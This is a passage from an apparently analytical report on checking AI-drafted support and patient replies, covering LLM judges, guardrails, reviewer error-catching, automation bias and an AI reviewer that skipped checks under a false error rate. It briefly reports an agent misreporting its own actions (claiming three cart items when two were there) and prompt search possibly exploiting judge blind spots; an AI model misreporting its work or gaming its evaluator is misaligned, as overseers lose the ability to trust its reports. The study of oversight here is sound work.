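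Search is a tool that the agent calls when it chooses, with a query it writes itself. In production the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. LinkedIn doesn't retrain the model, because support content changes too quickly, and improves the prompt instead. Software looks for better prompts in a way modelled on natural selection:

1. A language model writes a set of prompts from the company's business rules.
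2. The software runs each prompt on test cases and scores the results.
3. It keeps the best prompts, blends pairs of them and makes small changes.
4. It scores the new set and repeats the process.

A prompt that breaks a business rule is scored zero or thrown out, however well it performs. This keeps the rules in the prompt but doesn't guarantee that replies will follow them, since a model instructed not to promise refunds can still write a reply that promises one. The published gains from the search are small. On 30 requests that the agent had to either answer or send to a person, the best prompt got 20 right at the start and 22 after two rounds.

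The search for better prompts usually runs weekly. A new prompt or search setting must pass offline tests against the current version before LinkedIn releases it in stages. LinkedIn tries new ways of running the agent in new, low-traffic workflows before extending them to busy ones. If monitoring finds a problem, the service returns to the previous version. If an AI component fails, customers go to human support. Once, bad content got into the search index, and rebuilding the index would have taken hours. The team instead redirected queries to a collection it knew to be safe and recovered in minutes.

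### The offline test

Wang and colleagues ran 100 anonymised support interactions through four set-ups, several times each. A model judge, GPT-4.1, counted a response as hallucinated if it contained any factual claim that the retrieved articles did not support, so these rates are per response.

| Set-up | Responses with an unsupported claim | Complete responses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 5.3% | 78.7% |
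| Agent that alternates reasoning and searching | 4.8% | 79.0% |
| Agent that uses OpenAI's tool calling | 6.2% | 75.0% |
| Full LinkedIn system | under 0.1% | 87.8% |

Letting the agent control the search did not help consistently, as one such agent did slightly better than plain retrieval and the other slightly worse. Wang and colleagues credit the full system's result to constraints that make it write from the retrieved articles and not from memory. That is plausible, since a one-sentence instruction to do this worked well in the pilot study described earlier. The full system's responses were also the most complete, so it did not get its low hallucination rate by saying less.

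### What 100 interactions can establish

Even if the judge flagged no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could be nearly 3%. If the true rate is r, the chance of no errors in 100 independent cases is (1 − r)^100, which is about 5% when r is 3%. The usual margin of error doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because the formula gives zero when there are no errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals based on this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

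Running each interaction several times adds some evidence, but less than running the same number of independent interactions would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a sliding scale for related items. If the results within a group always agree, the group counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, each result counts separately.

The paper doesn't specify the number of runs, so suppose there were ten per interaction, giving 1,000 responses without an error. If the runs were independent, the upper limit on the error rate would fall from 3% to about 0.3%. If all ten runs of an interaction gave the same result, the limit would stay at 3%. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs, the 1,000 responses would be equivalent to about 182 independent ones (1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)), and the limit would be about 1.6%. Establishing an error rate under 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 independent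 responses with no errors.

The difference matters at LinkedIn's scale. In the live trial, the new system handled 45,669 conversations about product and technical questions. If each had one response, about 46 conversations would contain an unsupported claim at a rate of 0.1%, compared with about 1,370 at a rate of 3%.

The reduction is more certain than the final rate. All four set-ups handled the same interactions, and three of them had error rates around 5%.

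### How far to trust the judge

To calibrate the judge, three trained reviewers labelled a separate random sample of 100 support chats from premium subscribers, settling disagreements by majority vote. The judge combined several scores and matched the human labels 87% of the time. Without the groundedness score, agreement fell to 76%, the largest drop from removing any single score. With only one overall score, agreement was 67%.

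Agreement of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was. If 5% of responses contain an unsupported claim, a judge that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem at the Brazilian bank Nubank. On one check, a judge with a hand-written prompt matched the human labels 68.9% of the time, but always giving the most common label would have matched them 77.8% of the time. An optimised prompt raised the judge's agreement to 88.9%.

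Two other numbers are more useful: sensitivity, the share of bad responses that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of good ones that it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction that uses both. Applied to errors, it is

true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For plain retrieval, the judge flagged 5.3% of responses. If it catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 3% of good responses, the true error rate is about 3%. If it catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of good responses, the true rate is about 7%. LinkedIn's paper gives neither the judge's catch rate nor its false-flag rate, so nobody outside the company can correct the 5.3% figure.

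The judge flagged almost nothing in the full system's output, so the danger is missed errors, not false alarms. If the judge catches only half of all errors, finding none in 100 independent cases is still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6%.

The judge may also have missed more errors in the full system's responses than in the others. GPT-4.1 supplied the scores that guide LinkedIn's prompt search, so the search may have favoured prompts that produce errors GPT-4.1 doesn't detect. A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model's answers it scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that performs at chance. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Correcting both models' results with one shared calibration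 can make the worse model look better. LinkedIn could check for these problems by having people label a few hundred of the full system's responses.

### The live trial

LinkedIn then compared the new system with its previous agent, which had a hand-written prompt and a fixed search. It randomly assigned half of its users to each system for two weeks.

| Measure | Previous agent | New system | Change in percentage points |
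|---|---|---|---|
| Questions resolved without a person | 33.7% | 42.7% | +9.0 |
| Cancellations completed without a person | 61.9% | 66.6% | +4.8 |
| Requests sent to the right human team | 38.2% | 68.8% | +30.6 |

The two self-service results are statistically solid, since each is based on tens of thousands of conversations. The routing result comes from a fixed set of 356 labelled decisions, although the paper's abstract presents it as part of the live trial. The new system got about 245 of them right, compared with 136 for the old system. It would still have sent nearly a third of the requests to the wrong team, which weakens human support as a fallback.

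None of these measures is an error rate. Self-service rises whenever fewer conversations reach a person, which can happen because customers believe a false answer. Sam's invented device policy would probably have counted as a success for Cursor if the customer had believed it and stopped writing. LinkedIn also tracked customer satisfaction, ratings and other signals, and none got worse, but a customer who gives a good rating may not yet know that the answer was wrong.

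The trial can't show which change helped, because the new system combined an evolved prompt, agent-controlled search and continuous evaluation. The previous agent may also have been a weak comparison, since it sent most requests in the routing test to the wrong team.

### Finding what the knowledge base lacks

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints can stop the agent from inventing an answer but can't supply one that no document contains. Further improvement then depends on the documents. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about an agent that guides support staff. On 132 real cases, the paper traced the remaining gap to the content of the knowledge base, not to searching or writing.

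Software can easily detect that a page has changed. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public archive. The assistant's software computes a digital fingerprint of each file. If a fingerprint changes, the software builds a new index alongside the old one and swaps it in without interrupting the service. An optional link to shared folders checks for updates every 15 minutes. These checks don't detect a rule that changed while its page stayed the same, or a rule that nobody wrote down.

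Replies by human staff can reveal those gaps. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) built an agent for T-Tech that answers questions about a referral programme, described in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*. They had a model split 2,760 past staff replies into 8,680 factual claims and look for each claim in the agent's documents and customer records. About a quarter of the claims were not fully supported there. Roughly half of those concerned missing or incomplete customer records, which more help pages would not have fixed. Editors and developers used such findings to add missing rules and give the agent access to more data, and the knowledge base grew from about 34,000 tokens to 47,000.

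The result is also a reason not to train an agent to copy staff. An employee may correctly write "your bonus arrives on Friday" after opening a record that the agent can't see. An agent trained to imitate that reply learns to state a date without evidence.

Employees can also report gaps while they work. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Airbnb in which 40 support staff flagged missing knowledge while handling ordinary cases. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the judgements staff made during a conversation, but only 63.9% of those made afterwards. Staff could wait until the customer had a reply before giving other feedback, such as which of two drafts was better.

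### Checks before sending

LinkedIn's evaluators score logged conversations, so they can find an error only after a customer has read it. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot for couriers at the delivery company DoorDash that checks each reply before sending it. The first check takes little computation and measures how closely the reply resembles passages in the help articles. If the match is poor, a language model checks whether the articles support the reply and whether it fits the conversation and complies with company policy. If the reply fails, the system blocks it and can try again or bring in a person.

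This order saves time and money, but it probably misses some errors. "Returns are accepted within 120 days" closely resembles "Returns are accepted within 90 days", so a wrong number could pass the first check and never reach the second. Comparing each claim with the source would be more likely to catch it.

Jia and colleagues report that the guardrail cut hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. They give no starting rate, so the 90% cut could mean a fall from 20% to 2% or from 5% to 0.5%.

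T-Tech's agent checks its own draft against the evidence and the response rules. This may help less than it seems. When Stoianov and colleagues tried the step with GPT-5.5, the share of answers that a judge flagged fell only from 17.5% to 15.8%, and the answers met the customer's need slightly less often. Training did more. They rewarded a smaller model roughly in proportion to

p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

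where p measures how well the agent's retrieved evidence supports its claims, and c how much it covers of the facts that staff gave and the agent could verify. A reply with no supported claims earns almost nothing, and a fully supported reply that leaves out all the useful facts earns only 0.3. With further penalties for breaking rules, the trained model had a flag rate of 8.6%. The same model had 68.6% before training, and 58.6% when the researchers only searched for a better prompt. LinkedIn's method may therefore work less well for other models and tasks.

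A company can also restrict what the model can write. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial support service in which the model mainly picks an entry from a list of approved answers, asks for more detail or hands over to a person. The model has little room to invent a policy, but it can still pick the wrong entry. After launch, reviewers judged 89.5% of 1,508 sessions correct, compared with 79.0% for the older retrieval system, though the company did not randomly assign customers to the two systems.

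### Releases and monitoring

The four services with the fullest descriptions place their controls at different points.

| Service | Before a reply goes out | Before full release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Prompt restricts the agent to retrieved content | Offline tests, then staged release | Automatic scoring of logged conversations |
| DoorDash | Similarity check, then a model judge | Simulated conversations, then a randomised trial | The same automatic tests, and human review of a random sample |
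| T-Tech | Agent checks its own draft | Offline tests, randomised trials and expert review | Continued review by trained assessors |
| Nubank | Handover if data is missing or confidence is low | Offline tests, then 1–5% of traffic | Satisfaction, self-service, escalations and errors |

DoorDash tests changes to its chatbot on simulated customers before real customers see them. Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*, found that the chatbot misread fields and suggested non-existent policies when its prompt held too much raw data. They tried dozens of ways to condense the data into a short account of the case, testing each in more than 200 simulated conversations that took under five minutes in total. Hallucinations fell by 90% in simulation, and they report that the gain carried over to real customers. As with the guardrail,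 they don't give the starting rate.

Offline tests don't always predict which agent will perform better in live use. At Nubank, versions that failed fewer offline tests generally had more satisfied customers. But at T-Tech, a version trained to resemble staff answers won 74.2% of the offline comparisons in which the judge had a preference. In live use, it closed 78.6% of conversations without human help, compared with 84.4% for the alternative.

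A small release limits the harm from a bad version but also makes rare errors hard to see. If a service has 10,000 conversations a day and sends 1% of them to a new version, an error in one conversation out of 200 will occur about once every two days. Satisfaction scores would hardly move, so someone would have to read all 100 conversations each day to find it.

Unlike LinkedIn's paper, T-Tech's reports human-checked error rates from a working service, because its assessors read live conversations. These rates vary widely for the same trained agent.

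| What counts as an error | Who judged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim, distortion or broken rule, in an offline test | GPT-5.5 | 8.6% of text answers |
| Unsupported claim, in live conversations | Assessors | 0.6% of answers |
| Critical error, in live conversations | Assessors | 0.7% of segments |
| Any consultation error, in live conversations | Assessors | 9.3% of interactions |

The offline test's rate was higher partly because the test used only requests that the previous bot had failed to handle. The gap between 0.6% and 9.3% probably exists because an answer can be fully supported and still be poor advice. In a related review, the assessors' complaints included answers that confused the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it, and answers that left out when a bonus would be paid. The previous bot, which followed fixed scripts, did worse, making consultation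 errors in 25.9% of interactions.

T-Tech had decided in advance that the critical error rate must stay below 5%. In the review of 722 segments, the 95% confidence interval for that rate was 0.3% to 1.6%, entirely below the limit. Stoianov and colleagues also checked whether customers came back within 48 hours, since a return can mean that an answer ended the conversation without solving the problem. The share of customers who returned fell from 34.1% to 28.9%.

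## Doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients

LinkedIn and DoorDash check most replies with software, but many organisations rely on an employee to read each draft before it goes out. Hospitals are a well-documented example. Patients write to their doctors through an online portal, a language model drafts a reply, and a doctor or nurse edits and approves it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies published between 2023 and 2025 on such drafts.

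Doctors should be good at reviewing AI-drafted replies because they are qualified, responsible for what they send, and aware that a mistake could hurt someone. But they are also busy. Biro and Ratwani report in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* that primary care doctors handle almost 50 messages a day. A company whose reviewers have less expertise, or less at stake, has little reason to expect them to catch more errors than doctors do.

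### Four planted errors

In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area to answer 18 fictitious patient messages. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the doctor could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors:

- One misspelled the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
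- One understated the urgency of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's illness as a stomach bug, although the symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

On average, the doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 doctors corrected all four. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. So for each error, at least four doctors edited the draft but left the error in.

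In a survey after the task, 90% of the doctors found the AI drafts trustworthy, 75% found them safe to use and 70% found them accurate, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

An automatic check could have caught the first two errors by comparing the drug name with the patient's record and the vaccination advice with current guidance. It would have been less useful for the draft about the sick child, because general information about stomach viruses can be accurate. The danger was in what the draft left out, which only five of the 20 doctors noticed.

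The experiment was small and included only one error of each kind. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true share could be from about 43% to 82%. The doctors may have read less carefully than they would for their own patients, or more carefully because they knew researchers were watching. No control group wrote replies without a draft, so nobody knows how many of these doctors would have missed the ketoacidosis anyway.

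In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: by writing from scratch, by editing a draft from GPT-4o, and by telling the model what to change. Other doctors in the study, who didn't know how each answer had been written, rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with 7 of the edited drafts and 5 of those revised by instruction.

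A doctor with a draft may send safer replies than a doctor without one, even while missing errors in the draft. Much of the difference probably came from length. Answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters, while edited drafts averaged 335, and a very short answer can easily omit a warning. One poorly rated answer told a patient who asked about rest after surgery, "You can resume your daily activities."

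### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, it can lead people to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or to fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. Sending the outdated vaccination advice is an error of the first kind, and overlooking the child's ketoacidosis is one of the second.

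Expertise reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
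|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 healthcare professionals were less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they worked without it. It also notes that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check. A support employee who has to open three systems to confirm a delivery date will therefore be more tempted to trust the draft than one who can see the order record beside it.

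Biro and colleagues also suspect that the good drafts made the bad ones harder to spot. People monitor a reliable system less closely, because most of their checking finds nothing. This is plausible, but the experiment used only one error rate, so it can't show how much attention falls as errors become rarer.

If attention does fall, the laboratory results may understate how many errors doctors miss in practice. Errors were common in both experiments, occurring in 4 of 18 drafts and 12 of the last 40 mammograms. If only 2% of drafts contained a serious error, a doctor with 50 messages a day would see about one such draft a day. A doctor who missed two thirds of them would send two seriously wrong replies every three days, and a tired doctor might miss more.

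Better models would make fewer errors, but doctors could also catch a smaller share of them. If the share of drafts with errors fell from 4% to 2% while the share of those errors that doctors caught fell from a half to a quarter, the share of replies sent with errors would drop only from 2% to 1.5%.

### What edits reveal about errors

Every portal records both the draft and the final reply, but the edits between them are an unreliable measure of the draft's quality, because reviewers edit for many reasons and leave some errors in.

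In the cataract study, the doctors edited 34 of the 144 drafts they could change directly. Across both editing methods, Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and 9 rewordings, so fewer than one change in five corrected something wrong or ambiguous. Most deletions removed padding, such as a closing line telling the patient to consult a doctor.

Some of the corrections were important. One draft included the false claim that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery. One doctor changed this to say that they do use needles for some steps. Another doctor, who revised the draft by instructing the model, had it delete the sentence. This removed the error but left the patient's question unanswered, and an edit log would record only a small deletion.

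Doctors also left in advice they disagreed with. A draft told patients they could wash their hair after a week, but one doctor would have told them to wait two. He didn't change it because he thought it was "not completely wrong". A hospital that treated unedited drafts as correct would have counted this one as a success, along with the ketoacidosis reply that several doctors in the American experiment sent unchanged.

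Heavy editing, in turn, doesn't prove that a draft was wrong. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated editing at a hospital system linked to Dartmouth College by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written themselves. A model judge looked for each sentence of the clinician's reply in the draft. Anything missing counted as an addition, and anything left over in the draft counted as a deletion. The score combines the share of the draft that the clinician could keep (precision) with the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covered (recall):

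score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best commercial model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and an average score of 0.26. The researchers interpret the average score as a 26% reduction in editing.

That figure compares editing the draft with deleting all of it and then writing a reply, so it is easy to misread. Suppose the clinician's own reply would be 100 words long and the draft covers 43 of them. With a precision of 0.20, the draft would be about 215 words long, so the clinician would have to delete 172 words and add 57, a total of 229. That is 27% less than the 315 words involved in deleting the whole draft and writing a reply, but more than twice the 100 words needed to write one from scratch. Deleting is quicker than writing, so the draft might still save time, but the score can't show that it does.

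Replies written by one clinician scored no better when treated as drafts for another, averaging 0.24. Competent clinicians include different things in their replies, so much of the estimated editing reflects personal preference. The commercial models' scores also come from only 100 partly synthetic messages. The researchers kept real patient messages away from commercial models for privacy reasons. On those messages, the small local models averaged at most 0.14.

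Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but without extra guidance the local models did so in only 2% of drafts. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft discussed adjusting her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

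An AI support agent can make the same mistake by explaining a policy when it should have asked for the order number. The reviewer has to notice that the question is missing, and a fluent answer makes that harder.

Reviewers may also prefer one model's drafts to another's without finding them much more accurate. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared drafts from a hospital's own models with those from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software. For 51 messages, clinicians thought the hospital's drafts would need less editing than Epic's. The drafts differed most in completeness and empathy, and less in correctness.

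### Drafts in real inboxes

Doctors who use these systems at work discard most of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In three early trials with live messages, clinicians used between 12% and 20% of drafts on average, though use later rose to 35.8% in one of them. In that trial, clinicians sent 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

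Such low use does not rule out automation bias, because discarding a useless draft takes less vigilance than finding a subtle error in one that looks good enough to keep.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) catalogued errors in AI-drafted replies at Stanford. They started with a list of errors that physicians and researchers had drawn up. A language model then read 1,000 patient messages, each with its AI draft and the clinician's reply, and proposed a new category when an error didn't fit any on the list. After a physician reviewed the proposals, the list had 59 types of error in five groups: clinical reasoning, communication, accessibility, privacy and bias.

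The researchers then built a checker that uses the list. For each new draft, it retrieves up to five similar earlier messages from patients, with the clinicians' replies, preferably from the same physician and department. A language model uses these as examples of local practice to identify whether the draft contains an error and, if so, what type. Past replies can show what a good answer would include, so this use of retrieval differs from checking claims against a source.

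On 100 drafts that a physician had labelled, the examples raised the share of errors that the checker identified by exact type from 29% to 58%. The share of its labels that were correct rose from 23% to 44%. The checker was weakest on violations of clinic procedures, many of which the staff had never written down. The physician found errors in 57 of the 100 drafts, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate in ordinary messages, because the software had already flagged half the sample.

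Chen and colleagues ran the checker on 1,570 drafts and compared the 132 that clinicians had used with the rest. Used drafts averaged 0.27 flagged errors, compared with 0.69 for discarded ones. Incomplete answers, wrong names and another patient's data were less common in the used drafts, but a few subtler errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common.

This fits the idea that clinicians reject obvious errors and overlook omissions, but the evidence that they overlook omissions is thin. The drafts clinicians used contained only 36 flagged errors, so an increase of about one percentage point is at most one or two messages. The comparison also covers the drafts, not the replies patients received, so clinicians may have corrected some of these errors before sending.

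Biro and Ratwani describe a simulation in which AI tools listened to scripted medical consultations and wrote 44 notes. The notes contained 127 errors, and omissions were again the most common type, ahead of invented information. Physicians took almost four and a half minutes to correct each note.

### Showing reviewers the evidence

A reviewer has more to check when an agent searches and acts than when it only drafts a message. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies that tested whether a better display helps reviewers. The studies used Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an agent that browses websites and records its steps with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

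In the first study, participants used the ordinary display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. Another participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two of them.

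The second study tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links from its claims to screenshots, and a list of the requirements a correct answer had to meet and of the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers identified | Correct answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Linked evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
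| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart, which emphasised the process most, did worst. Some participants trusted an answer because it had linked evidence, without opening all of it. The list of requirements and assumptions seemed most useful, but participants took over two minutes longer per answer with it. Each display was used with different tasks, so the questions may explain some of the differences.

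In the third study, the researchers combined the list with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
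| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was two judgements out of 48, too few to mean much. The published averages also imply that participants found the same number of errors with each display, 13 out of 24. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that people using the ordinary display had rejected.

The new display therefore helped people find errors faster but not find more of them, and it made them more confident when they were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be partly to blame. The ticks followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. A company that marks claims in a draft as "verified" could mislead its reviewers in the same way, especially if its checker misses as many errors as the checkers described earlier.

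The participants could also use a browser and redo the task themselves, and many did, which may have hidden some benefit of the new display. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday work.

### Testing the reviewers

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that having a person in the process is not evidence of control if that person lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to reject an output. It proposes testing whether reviewers can reject bad outputs. One way is to plant errors, as Biro and colleagues did, and count how many the reviewers catch.

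*EduPanel* (2026) used planted errors to test experts reviewing AI ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but 29% of the smallest. They were also reluctant to act on their doubts, revising their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% without one.

A company could do the same with drafts, as long as its software stops the planted errors from reaching customers. It would learn its reviewers' catch rate, which it can't learn from edit counts. With 100 planted errors and a catch rate of 44%, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors more common, but *EduPanel* measured detection and did not test whether it improved with practice.

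The evidence for other changes to review is weaker. Biro and Ratwani suggest highlighting critical details such as medication names, and Sharma and colleagues suggest periodic audits and asking doctors to justify their edits, but neither study tested its suggestions. Forced checks make people think before they accept an answer, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues leave them to future work. Adding explanations is not a dependable remedy because they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes.

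Any additional check also uses up time the draft was meant to save. In the cataract study, writing an answer from scratch took 52 seconds on average, and handling a draft took 28 when doctors could edit it directly. But the drafts they edited took 50 seconds each, about as long as writing from scratch. By calculation, the drafts they left unchanged took about 21 seconds each, so these accounted for almost all the time saved. Telling the model what to change was slower, at 85 seconds for each answer revised.

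AI drafts have saved modest amounts of time in real inboxes. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts save about 20 seconds per message, though the effort of reviewing them may offset this. In a trial included in the review by Hu and colleagues, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took no less time to reply and sent longer messages. If a draft saves 20 seconds, a mandatory 30-second check makes replying slower than it would be without AI. The check could still be worthwhile for a message about chest pain, but it would be hard to justify for one about parking.

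## When to send, check or hand over a draft: an experiment with client briefs

Few companies can check every draft carefully, so they must decide which drafts to send unread, which to check and which cases to hand to a person. The decision depends partly on how often drafts are wrong. In an experiment with AI models as reviewers, Lijo (2026) found in *Counting the Bandages* that a reviewer who misjudges that rate can save minutes of checking but let through errors that waste hours.

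### The experiment

Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for the quarter ending 30 June 2026, nine figures in all. The correct values came from official filings newer than the models' training data, so the reviewer could not know them from memory. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, wrote the drafts. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them, such as a number from an earlier quarter or one with two digits swapped.

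Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed each draft. Its only tool showed one line of one company's accounts at a time, so nine look-ups covered the whole brief. The prompt included the drafter's error rate. It also set the time lost at three minutes for each look-up and ten hours for each wrong figure that reached the client. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes lost, and it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty (27 ÷ 600).

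In the main comparison, the model reviewed the same 40 drafts under three different prompts. Twelve of the drafts (30%) had a wrong figure.

| Error rate stated in the prompt | Reviews with no look-up | Faulty drafts that reached the client |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (true) | 0 of 40 | 0 of 12 |
| 3% (false) | 29 of 40 | 9 of 12 |
| 3%, with a warning that the record was unverified | at least 26 of 40 | 7 of 12 |

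With the false rate, a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of all briefs. The reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the errors it let through added an average of 135 minutes per draft (0.225 × 600). The shortcut would have saved time overall only if each error took less than about 95 minutes to correct.

The reviewer's reasoning was sound, given the information in the prompt. At a 3% error rate, skipping the check loses an average of 18 minutes, compared with 27 for doing it. The errors got through because the reviewer opened fewer lines. When it did open a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the brief in all 20 cases.

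The warning barely helped. In 26 reviews, the model wrote that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing. A company setting up an AI reviewer would probably do better to require a minimum number of checks than to tell it to be sceptical.

Even a small minimum number of look-ups would have been useful. In a separate test, one look-up caught 32% of the planted errors, three caught 48% and nine caught all of them. At a stated error rate of 3%, a single look-up takes three minutes and saves nearly six on average (0.03 × 0.32 × 600). But the model rarely made partial checks. In 96% of 120 reviews with truthful error rates, it made either no look-ups or all nine.

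The experiment used one reviewer model, planted errors and explicit costs, so it can't show how an employee would react to the same information. A study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo reanalyses, provides similar evidence about people. The researchers gave consultants a task that they knew GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. The consultants with GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, but they may also have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment had no consequences for them.

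### A rule for reviewing drafts

The arithmetic in the reviewer's prompt can be extended to reviewers who miss some errors. Reviewing a draft is worthwhile when

chance of error × chance that review catches it × loss avoided > cost of review

Catching an error before sending a draft saves what the error would have cost afterward, minus the cost of fixing it. Suppose that 2% of a company's drafts contain an error, catching each error saves $300, and each review costs $3.

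| Share of errors that review catches | Average saving per draft | Net result for 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| One third | $2.00 | loses $1,000 |
| Half | $3.00 | breaks even |
| 90% | $5.40 | gains $2,400 |

The doctors in the experiment by Biro and colleagues caught about a third of errors. If the company's reviewers catch a similar share, it should make the review cheaper or more accurate, or reserve it for drafts where an error would cost more. Even if the company doesn't know exactly what an error costs, it can calculate the loss per error above which review saves money. That loss is $450 if reviewers catch a third of errors and about $167 if they catch 90%.

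The rule leaves out the harm reviewers do when they change correct drafts. It also relies on average losses, which suits refunds better than advice about chest pain, where a rare error could be catastrophic.

A company has to estimate the error rate by checking a sample of drafts. If reviewers catch 90% of errors, the company in the example can stop reviewing once fewer than about 1.1% of drafts are faulty. To be 95% confident of this, it needs about 270 drafts in a row without an error, all on the same kind of task. Haiku made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so its error rate is below 2.1% at the same confidence level. That was under the 4.5% break-even point, so at those stakes the company could have skipped the review. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet also cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone.

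Lijo also offers a mathematical model of how long a reviewer should spend on each draft. It predicts that better drafting models will reduce review time before they reduce the errors customers see. A reviewer should stop when another minute of checking is likely to save less than a minute of later work. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to fix and 600 to deal with after sending, the reviewer should stop when about 0.85% of drafts would still go out with an error (5 ÷ 590). That means spending about four minutes on each draft if 2% are faulty and about 16 minutes if 20% are, with customers receiving the same share of errors in both cases. The experiment could not test this prediction, because a reviewer that made all nine look-ups missed nothing.

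### Confidence thresholds

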